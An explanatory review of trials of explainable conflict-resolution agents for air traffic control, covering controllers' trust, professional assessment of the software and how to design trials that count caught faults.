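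Falcon plans each aircraft's whole route through the sector as a list of waypoints and levels. It uses an evolution strategy, which scores a batch of slightly different plans and centres the next batch on the better ones. It repeats this until it has a plan that keeps the aircraft apart and brings each one to its agreed exit as efficiently as possible.

Neither agent is a learned model, so controllers' reactions to them are only indirect evidence about learned advice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* reports that Bluebird has also trained an agent by reinforcement learning, but these studies did not include it.

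To show what drives the agents' choices, Procter and colleagues used a display that circles the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what the agent can do with a selected aircraft. For Hawk, this is any aircraft that might lose separation with the selected one. Falcon also includes aircraft that affect the selected one indirectly. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for its most efficient plan and identifies the aircraft in the way. It then adds the aircraft that are in the way of those, and plans for the whole group together. If a new arrival's best route conflicts with aircraft A, and A's route conflicts with B, Falcon treats both A and B as relevant to the new arrival, even if the new arrival will never go near B.

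The display draws Falcon's plans as magenta lines and, for both agents, lists recent clearances in the corner of the screen. Hawk has no plan, so controllers have to guess what it will do next from its recent clearances.

### What controllers said as they watched

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud about the agent's behaviour as they watched it. The researchers then looked at whether the agents had picked the right aircraft as relevant, whether the clearances made sense given that traffic, and how both affected trust.

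The circles helped controllers find the cause of some mistakes. When they saw Hawk treat a 12-knot difference in speed as a danger, they knew what it was reacting to and why that was too cautious. They had less success with aircraft AKK8. Hawk kept it on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it return to its own route. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," one said. They could tell this was poor controlling, but the display did not show which rule was responsible.

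Controllers liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". In the example above, a controller who wants to check the new arrival's plan also has to check the plans for A and B, because Falcon chose all three together. Hawk's circles are easier to read, partly because Hawk takes less into account.

Seeing the reasoning did not make controllers trust an agent whose work they thought was poor. One controller, who described watching an agent miss an early plan for a pair of aircraft and then repeat the mistake, said that "you build up a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn trust if it doesn't control traffic to a professional standard. The controllers often thought the agents fell short of that standard.

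These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't say how many controllers took part or how common each opinion was, and they support their conclusions with a few quotations. They also don't describe any sessions without the circles and plans, so it is hard to tell how much the display contributed. For example, a controller could notice AKK8's needless heading on an ordinary radar screen.

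### Marking software like a trainee

Air traffic control colleges have to define good controlling in order to examine trainees. NATS starts its trainees on Area Basic, a five-month course that follows requirements from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. They work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and instructors grade each one.

Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the exercises in Bluebird's simulator after a year of workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course a program could reasonably take. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like. The three 30-minute final exercises stay hidden, as they do for students.

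An instructor watches each final exercise, grades the agent on a four-point scale in four areas, and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each area is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and an isolated slip will usually not fail a candidate, though a pattern of slips may.

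Both agents took the assessment in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers had revised it:

| Area | What it covers | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping aircraft apart in a way that does not depend on further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Well-judged headings, climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
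| Planning | Allowing for traffic that has yet to interact | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The college expects students to do more than avoid a loss of separation. They have to *ensure* separation by giving clearances that stay safe if the wind changes, the pilot is slow or the radio fails. This helps explain why the safety grades were not higher, even though the assessor's comments mention no loss of separation by either agent.

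Suppose aircraft A is at flight level 340 and needs to climb to 380, while aircraft B is level at 360 and will come within 5 miles of A in three minutes. If A climbs straight away at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above B after two minutes, with a minute to spare, so a prediction would show no conflict. But if the pilot starts 30 seconds late and climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, A will be only 500 feet above B when they come within 5 miles. The fail-safe technique is to clear A only to flight level 350 until the two have passed, so that A stays 1,000 feet below B even if the radio fails.

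Hawk's assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. Controllers in the other study had found Hawk too cautious about a slow catch-up. The agent therefore seems to have been cautious in the wrong situations, which wider margins everywhere would not fix. However, the two studies may not have used the same version of Hawk.

Falcon's grade for controlling is more debatable. Carvell and colleagues explain that Falcon searches for highly optimised paths, whereas the college teaches orderly, repeatable techniques. Some of those techniques have a clear purpose, such as the climb to flight level 350. Others may persist mostly because instructors recognise them, and a marking scheme based on them could penalise a good solution for being unfamiliar. This is also a conformance problem, but the solution is compared with the profession's habits rather than one controller's.

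Assessors who judge by behaviour may also credit a program with planning it doesn't do. In August, after Hawk's developers had changed its logic to identify conflicts earlier, the assessor wrote that "forward planning was taking place", because aircraft were in position early enough to climb or descend past one another. Yet Procter and colleagues state that Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance. The assessor's inference was reasonable and would probably be safe with a student, but a program can produce the same behaviour without planning, by following a rule that works in Medway's traffic and may not work in other traffic.

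Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by students and some by agents. The instructors' agreement about the ranking was 0.64 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. That is well above chance, though an agent near the borderline might do better with one instructor than another. The instructors agreed about the agents as much as they did about the students.

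The instructors graded how the agents handled traffic. Nobody varied what the agents explained, so the assessment can't isolate the effect of an explanation, but it does show that professionals can judge traffic handling in detail without one.

### Replaying a decision

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, another rule-based Bluebird agent. Mallard keeps a history that people can replay, which is meant to let them find out why it made a decision, much as an instructor can ask a student why they left an aircraft on a heading. It is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side.

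Mallard gives each aircraft an efficient plan and simulates the sector up to an hour ahead, including versions in which the wind changes, pilots respond late or the radio fails for 15 minutes. The radio test is close to the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet. If two aircraft come too close in any version, Mallard assigns the conflict to one of 36 classes, based on the aircraft's vertical movement (four types), the angle between their paths (three) and their relative speed (three). Each class has a ranked list of strategies.

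When two aircraft are meeting head-on at the same level, the first strategy on the list moves each one into the lane on the same side, for example its own right. The lanes are 7 miles apart, and aircraft on these routes stay within a mile of their line, so at least 5 miles remain between them. Mallard puts this change into both plans and simulates the whole sector again. If one aircraft now conflicts with a third, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too. If it can't find a safe plan for every aircraft within three changes, it backtracks and tries the next strategy, having one aircraft descend.

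The history links each conflict to its class, the strategy Mallard chose and the resulting changes to the plans. A reviewer can move back and forth along a timeline and watch the predicted conflict develop. When the outcome looks wrong, the reviewer can check for three faults, each needing a different repair: Mallard predicted the traffic badly, misclassified the conflict or ranked the strategies in an order that controllers wouldn't use.

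A history like this could probably have settled the question about AKK8, but controllers watching Hawk had only the list of clearances. Mallard attaches two conditions to every instruction, one that triggers it and one that completes it, such as two aircraft having passed each other. A reviewer could look up the instruction that was keeping an aircraft off its route and see whether the completing condition was badly chosen or had not come true yet.

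An instructor still can't always learn from the record why Mallard didn't use a particular strategy. Mallard stops at the first complete plan that passes its tests, so it may never have tried the third strategy on its list, for example. The paper describes a record of the strategies Mallard chose but doesn't mention a record of those it tried and dropped. AWARE's tool stores the reason for each rejection, so it would be more useful to a controller who had the rejected option in mind.

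The designers intend the history for training and review. They propose a much sparser display for live work, with the planned routes, the clearances ready to issue, and alerts. Controllers and instructors who walked through Mallard's logic found it broadly familiar. But Mallard has handled only a few of the training exercises so far, and nobody has tested either display with controllers.

### Learning the profession's choices: JARVIS

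Writing a profession's standards into rules takes years of interviews and workshops. JARVIS, the SESAR project introduced earlier, aims to learn them from examples instead. ENAC's *JARVIS* (2025) says the project's assistant for controllers uses historical data "to mimic human reasoning", which should help controllers understand and accept it. However, the data record people's choices without the reasons for them.

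According to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024), the project collected its examples in a simulator, where 40 qualified controllers and students worked through medium and heavy traffic between May and July 2024. The sessions produced about 1,500 conflicts in more than 50 hours, or some 37 per person. That is almost the same as in MAHALO, where 36 turned out to be too few to model individuals. The total is more reasonable for modelling the whole group, but the group includes students, whose choices an experienced controller may not want to copy.

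The trial took place at ENAC in March 2025. The eight controllers Unmanned Airspace mentions each had more than ten years of experience, and software simulated the pilots and neighbouring sectors. According to ENAC (2025), the controllers spent three days separating traffic with conflict detection alone, with conflict detection and the learned advice, or with advice based on expert judgment.

According to a later announcement by ENAC (2025), an Airbus tool called TESLA predicts the traffic and works out possible clearances, and the part under test ranks them by what controllers prefer. This part is called CORA (Conflict Resolution Advisory) but is not EUROCONTROL's much older assistant of the same name. If the model learned only the ranking, its mistakes would usually be clumsy choices among workable clearances, but the ranking would still be no safer than TESLA's predictions. The volunteers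 could also see TESLA when they produced the training data. If it was already showing proposals, the model may have learned some of TESLA's biases along with the volunteers' preferences.

Comparing the two kinds of advice is a good way to test whether learning from controllers gives better results than asking experts to write down what they would do, and the detection-only condition shows whether advice helps at all. But the conditions don't differ in how much the software explains, at least as ENAC describes them. If the controllers preferred the learned advice, it would probably be because it resembled their own.

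The public announcements of the trial contain no figures for trust, workload or acceptance. SESAR considered it too early at the time to give even provisional outcomes. ENAC planned another session with more controllers for May 2025 and promised results by the end of that year. CORDIS lists a validation report for the air traffic control assistant among the project's results. *Human-AI Teaming*, one of the project's conference papers, draws on a workshop with people who design digital assistants and does not report on the controllers at ENAC. It discusses, among other things, whether AI should be a teammate or just a tool.

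JARVIS was also at a laboratory stage. CORDIS lists the assistant's target as technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which is further along than TAPAS but well short of use in a working control room.

### Does passing the test earn trust?

The TAPAS team concluded that reliability comes first, and the comments on Hawk and Falcon suggest the same. Controllers already treat one another this way. They don't ask a colleague to justify each clearance, because the colleague has passed the same examinations and has a record they can see.

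A professional examination also reveals much more than a count of failures would. An agent that lost separation once an hour on average would be disastrous, but it would still have a 22% chance of getting through 90 minutes without a loss. An agent that lost separation once every ten hours would have an 86% chance. A clean record in three half-hour exercises is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Hawk never lost separation, but the assessor still found seven safety faults in its work, because an instructor can recognise a risky clearance even when it causes no loss.

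That is a strong argument for judging software by professional standards, but it works better for people than for programs. An examiner who sees a student handle three crossing conflicts well can assume that the student understands them. A program may perform well without such understanding, and it can then fail abruptly when the traffic is unfamiliar, as happened with the version of TAPAS's network that did well only on its training scenarios.

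Hidden exercises lose some of their value as a test once they have been used. Hawk's developers received detailed reports on the January assessment, changed the agent to address the criticisms, and entered it again. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three final exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones twice. Its better grades may reflect better controlling in general, or partly rules that happen to suit those 90 minutes, and a new set of exercises would show which.

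Even a full pass would cover only a small part of the job. Area Basic is the first stage of training, and students have more to complete before they get a licence. Carvell and colleagues left radio communication and human factors out of the agents' version, fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and made wind optional. They also designed the exercises so that every aircraft can reach its agreed exit level, which means an agent could perform perfectly without ever having to tell the next sector that an aircraft won't make its agreed level.

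More testing will help, but no set of exercises can include everything that might happen in a real sector. In untested situations, trust depends on judging whether the agent will behave as it did before, and an explanation can inform that judgment. The controllers who saw Hawk mark an aircraft because of a 12-knot catch-up could see that the decision was poor and suspect that Hawk reacts to any catch-up, however slow. An instructor could test this by setting up catch-ups at 5, 12 and 40 knots and seeing whether Hawk treats them all alike.

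To help controllers anticipate an agent's mistakes, an explanation has to describe what the agent actually does. Hawk's circles come from the rules it follows, so a suspicion based on them has a fair chance of being right. A learned ranking like the one in JARVIS has no such rules to draw on. ENAC's controllers could judge whether its choices looked professional in the traffic they were given, but to learn when it would stop choosing well, they could have done little except watch it handle more traffic.

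## Can these trials show whether explanations make control safer?

A display makes control safer if it helps controllers stop dangerous advisories without making them reject more of the good ones. Most of the trials measured something else:

| Trial | Source of the advice | Learned? | Participants | Task | Compared with an unexplained display? | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFASA | Replays of human solutions | No | 16 controllers | Accept or reject advice in short, speeded-up scenarios | No | Acceptance, agreement, response time |
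| TAPAS | Neural network | Yes | Controllers, number not given | Control one of two Madrid sectors | No | Questionnaires, debriefings, observation |
| ARTIMATION | Genetic algorithm | No | 21 experts and students | Study an advisory, then draw a solution | Yes, nearly | Ratings, debriefings, EEG |
| MAHALO | Network (group), researchers (personal), tuned geometric resolver (optimal) | Partly | 32 controllers | Accept or change advice on one conflict per run | Yes | Acceptance, response time, change to the CPA, four ratings |
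| JARVIS | Model of controllers' decisions, or expert judgment | Partly | 8 controllers | Control simulated traffic | None described | No figures published |
| Procter and colleagues | Rules or an optimiser | No | Controllers, number not given | Watch and comment | No | Spoken comments |
| Fennedy and colleagues | Imaginary software | – | 8 controllers | Discuss an imaginary conflict | No | Stated needs |

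Only ARTIMATION and MAHALO compared explained advice with a plainer display, and only MAHALO's group advice came from a network trained to choose the manoeuvre. None of the published accounts describes a trial that mixed faulty advisories with sound ones and counted how many of the faulty ones controllers caught on each display. TAPAS staged malfunctions but had no second display for comparison.

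### A hundred advisories

Suppose a resolver gives 100 advisories, 10 of them unsuitable because they turn an aircraft towards a third one. Controllers accept 80 of the 100 on each of two displays:

| | Display 1 | Display 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted | 72 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| Sound advisories rejected | 18 of 90 | 11 of 90 |
| Unsuitable advisories accepted | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
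| Unsuitable advisories rejected | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |

With display 1, controllers accept 80% of the sound advisories and 80% of the unsuitable ones, so they do no better than if they rejected one in five at random. With display 2, they reject nearly all the unsuitable ones. Overall acceptance is the same with both displays, so a trial that reported only acceptance would find no difference. A third display might raise acceptance to 90%, with controllers accepting 81 of 90 sound advisories and 9 of 10 unsuitable ones. It would look better than display 1, although controllers would reject only one unsuitable advisory instead of two.

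Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, which happens 8 times out of 10 with display 1 and once out of 10 with display 2. Under-reliance means rejecting sound advice, which happens 18 times out of 90 with display 1 and 11 times out of 90 with display 2. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calls these errors misuse and disuse. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also includes in over-reliance handing a decision to an AI system that shouldn't be making it.

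Accepting a bad advisory is usually more dangerous than rejecting a sound one. A controller who rejects a sound advisory usually has another safe solution that takes a few more seconds or miles, while one who accepts a turn towards a third aircraft may lose separation. Rejecting bad advice doesn't guarantee safety, since the controller's own solution may come too late. A trial therefore has to follow the traffic until the conflict is over.

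### The first time the resolver is wrong

*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment. It combined an automated conflict resolver with a side view of the traffic, which shows the levels aircraft are flying at or will pass through. A radar screen shows traffic from above, so the controller has to picture climbs and descents.

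*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk at NASA by one of the researchers, describes the set-up. Across two experiments, 48 people with air traffic control experience took part, half of them with the side view. They first worked through several blocks of traffic in which the resolver was always right. Then it gave an advisory that would avoid one aircraft but create a conflict with another. For example, it might advise climbing aircraft A from flight level 350 to 370 to avoid B when C is already at 370. The side view would show A's new path meeting C's. Without it, the controller would have to notice C's level and work out that the paths would meet.

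The main measure was the share of conflicts that participants solved without a loss of separation. Trapsilawati and colleagues report that the resolver improved this share by 13.7% over working by hand and cut workload by 46.4%. Performance dropped when the resolver first failed, but the side view gave participants better awareness of the traffic, which offset the drop by 30%. Wickens adds that the side view also helped slightly when the advice was right.

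This is good evidence that showing controllers more of the traffic can help them cope with bad advice, but weaker evidence about explanations of a resolver. Wickens counts the side view as transparency because it shows the raw data behind the advice, but it would be useful even without a resolver and doesn't show why the software chose a climb. The side view also suited the fault in the talk's example, and might not have made a turn into a third aircraft at the same level any easier to spot.

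The long run of good advice before the failure was important to the design. Wickens argues that people cope worst with the first failure because they have stopped checking, and that the problem gets worse as the automation does more of the work. In a simulated robot-arm task, the guidance was right for six runs and then steered the arm into a table on the seventh. An autopilot gave better results than steering by hand along a guidance line while the guidance was right, but worse results when it was wrong. A trial with only sound advice would not have shown this reversal.

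### Do explanations reduce over-reliance in other fields?

Other fields have larger experiments with deliberately imperfect advice, although their participants are seldom professionals. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

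Overall accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 65%, because people followed a mostly correct system more often. Per 100 cars, they followed about 3.5 more pieces of correct advice and 0.6 more pieces of wrong advice. If those estimates are right, the explanations would do more harm than good wherever following wrong advice is more than about six times as harmful as ignoring correct advice, which could easily be the case for a conflict advisory.

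Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on photographs of the car and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them lowered the share of errors participants caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both assessments came from the same AI model, and their agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment.

A resolver's advisory and its predicted separation can likewise agree with each other even though the prediction is wrong. If both aircraft in the crossing example are 40 miles from the crossing and the software places B 7.5 miles behind its true position, it could advise A to turn 5 degrees left and predict a closest point of approach (CPA) of 8.0 miles. The actual CPA after that turn would be 2.5 miles.

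Research on people who supervise uncrewed vehicles is more encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews in which more transparent displays were associated with better decisions about when to follow the automation, with no increase in time taken or perceived workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the same general pattern, but also mentions studies that found no benefit, as well as a bias towards agreeing with the automation.

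The difference may be partly due to what the explanations contain. Transparent displays for vehicle supervisors can include the predicted outcome of following the advice, which the supervisor can compare with the task. The explanations for car buyers described how the AI had reached its answer and, as Mishra and colleagues point out, gave no further evidence about the car. In air traffic control, this would favour explaining the traffic rather than how the network reached its advice.

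The task closest to air traffic control was steering one ship away from another. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports an experiment in which students did this with software that advised the wrong direction in 4 of 32 cases. The students first read which factors the software used, and they followed its advice more and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. But the software had also changed to take account of the rule to pass behind the other ship, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the software's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit.

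Trust ratings are a poor substitute for counting errors. Pharmer and colleagues found a fairly weak correlation between how much people trusted the software and how often they followed its advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

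Expertise doesn't stop people from following wrong advice either. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Less experienced readers did much worse. Experienced controllers may be better than radiologists at catching bad advice, since they can often see the consequences on the radar screen, but this shouldn't be assumed.

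### What 18 controllers can reveal

The controller trials were small, which limits what their null results mean. When everyone uses both displays, researchers can describe the effect by dividing the average difference between the displays by the standard deviation of those differences, which measures how much they vary from person to person. With the usual significance threshold of .05, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

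Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 / √n

Here n is the number of people. The 2.8 is 1.96, the cut-off for significance, plus 0.84, the extra distance needed for 80% of results to fall beyond that cut-off.

| People | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 14 (MAHALO, Sweden) | 0.75 |
| 18 (MAHALO, Italy) | 0.66 |
| 21 (ARTIMATION) | 0.61 |
| 87 | 0.30 |

Suppose controllers rate their agreement with an advisory from 0 to 100, and the difference between their ratings on two displays has a standard deviation of 20 points. A trial with 18 people could reliably detect an average difference of 13 points. If the true difference were 6 points, the trial would have only about a 25% chance of detecting it.

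A null result from such a trial might be an average difference of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 12. That would make a very large effect unlikely but would still be consistent with a useful improvement or moderate harm. MAHALO's failure to find a main effect of its displays has to be read the same way.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 18 people and the same spread, a difference has to reach about 10 points to be significant, so a true difference of 6 would be significant only if chance inflated the measured difference. This is another reason to wait until results close to the threshold, such as the conflicting ones from ARTIMATION, have been repeated.

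Because these trials included only safe advisories, adding participants would have given a more precise estimate of how often people accept safe advisories, but it would not have tested safety.

### One conflict at a time

MAHALO and ARTIMATION also made the controller's job much easier than it is in practice. Westin and colleagues had each controller for only three hours, so they used two conflicts, with two aircraft in each, and showed each conflict nine times. By the last few runs, some controllers may have known what they wanted to do before the advisory appeared. Changing the order of the runs stops this from favouring one display, but controllers who already know the answer have little use for an explanation on any display.

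The simulator also paused for ratings after every response. In a real sector, an aircraft flying at 480 knots moves 2.7 nautical miles while a controller spends 20 seconds on an advisory. During a pause, nothing moves, and the controller can catch up with the traffic. In the first MAHALO session, controllers also sent their clearances by datalink, so they didn't have to listen to pilots read them back.

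These conditions could bias the results in either direction. A quiet simulation gives controllers time to read an explanation, which should make it look more useful than it would be at work. But it also gives them time to check the advice without an explanation, so having one helps less.

Novelty also makes the results hard to interpret. People take longer to read an unfamiliar display, but they may also pay it more attention. A trial with only a few hours of practice can't show whether controllers would eventually read the explanation at a glance or stop looking at it.

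*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a more demanding simulation, set in an ENAC training sector with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three simultaneous conflicts. It lasted 24 minutes, and the automation malfunctioned in the final third. The simulation varied the level of automation rather than the explanation, but similar traffic would suit a trial of explanations.

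### A trial that would answer the question

A better trial would compare two displays for the same learned resolver. One would show only the manoeuvre. The other would also show the predicted separation, why the obvious alternative fails, and any assumption about nearby traffic. A separate experiment could test whether controllers catch more faults when their training beforehand includes explanations of the network itself.

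*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests running a pilot without explanations first, to find out what information people lack. In these trials, the pilot would show which faults controllers miss on the plain display, so that explanations could focus on those faults, since there is little point in explaining the ones controllers already catch.

The main trial would then include several kinds of fault, because a display that reveals one may hide another:

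| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New conflict | A's turn takes it towards C | Highlighting C and the predicted separation |
| False position | The software places B 7.5 miles too far back | Comparing the software's position for B with the radar |
| Wrong assumption | The software expects C to stay level, but C is about to climb | Stating the assumption |
| Incomplete advice | Nobody tells A to rejoin its route | Listing the next step |

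The first three would have to lead to a loss of separation if the controller did nothing, so that they are clearly faults and not differences in preference. Researchers would analyse the fourth separately. Some faulty advisories should resemble the controller's usual solution and others should not, because MUFASA did not establish whether people accept unsafe advice that resembles their own solutions. Some sound advisories should look unfamiliar, to test for under-reliance.

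Both displays need equivalent faults, with the traffic rotated so that controllers don't recognise it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used a similar experimental control in an air traffic simulation, where two levels of automation failed on the same six conflicts. Controllers should know that the resolver can be wrong, but not how often. They also need a way to take over an aircraft without pressing "accept", or they will sometimes press it only to get manual control.

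Suppose 40 controllers each spend two days on each display, half of them starting with the plain one. They work a busy sector with radio calls and several conflicts at once, and receive 60 advisories a day. All the advice is sound on the first day with each display, but six of the 60 advisories are dangerous on the second.

The main outcome would be the share of dangerous advisories that controllers reject or correct in time. Researchers would also count the sound advisories that controllers reject and every loss of separation in the sector, including those far from the advisory. Instructors who don't know which display was in use could review recordings for riskier habits that didn't lead to a loss of separation. An extra day with conflict detection but no resolver would show whether the resolver makes control safer at all.

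With only six faults per display, each controller's results would vary a lot by chance. If the difference between displays had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across controllers, a trial with 40 controllers could reliably detect an average difference of about 13 points, such as catching 73% of the dangerous advisories instead of 60%. With 18 controllers, the average difference would have to be about 20 points.

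The first fault needs its own analysis, because controllers will be more alert after it. Only 20 people would see it on each display, which is enough to detect a rise from 60% to about 94%, but not a much smaller one. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would take about 80 controllers per display. That may be more than any one control centre can spare, so several centres would probably have to run the same trial and combine their results.

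Even then, faults in the trials would be far too frequent. If a resolver in service made one dangerous mistake in 1,000 advisories, a controller who received 60 advisories a day would see a mistake about every 17 working days, and would probably be less ready for it than a trial participant who had already seen six that morning. Once control centres have introduced a resolver, they could study how controllers handle rare faults by planting a single unannounced fault in each controller's routine simulator training.
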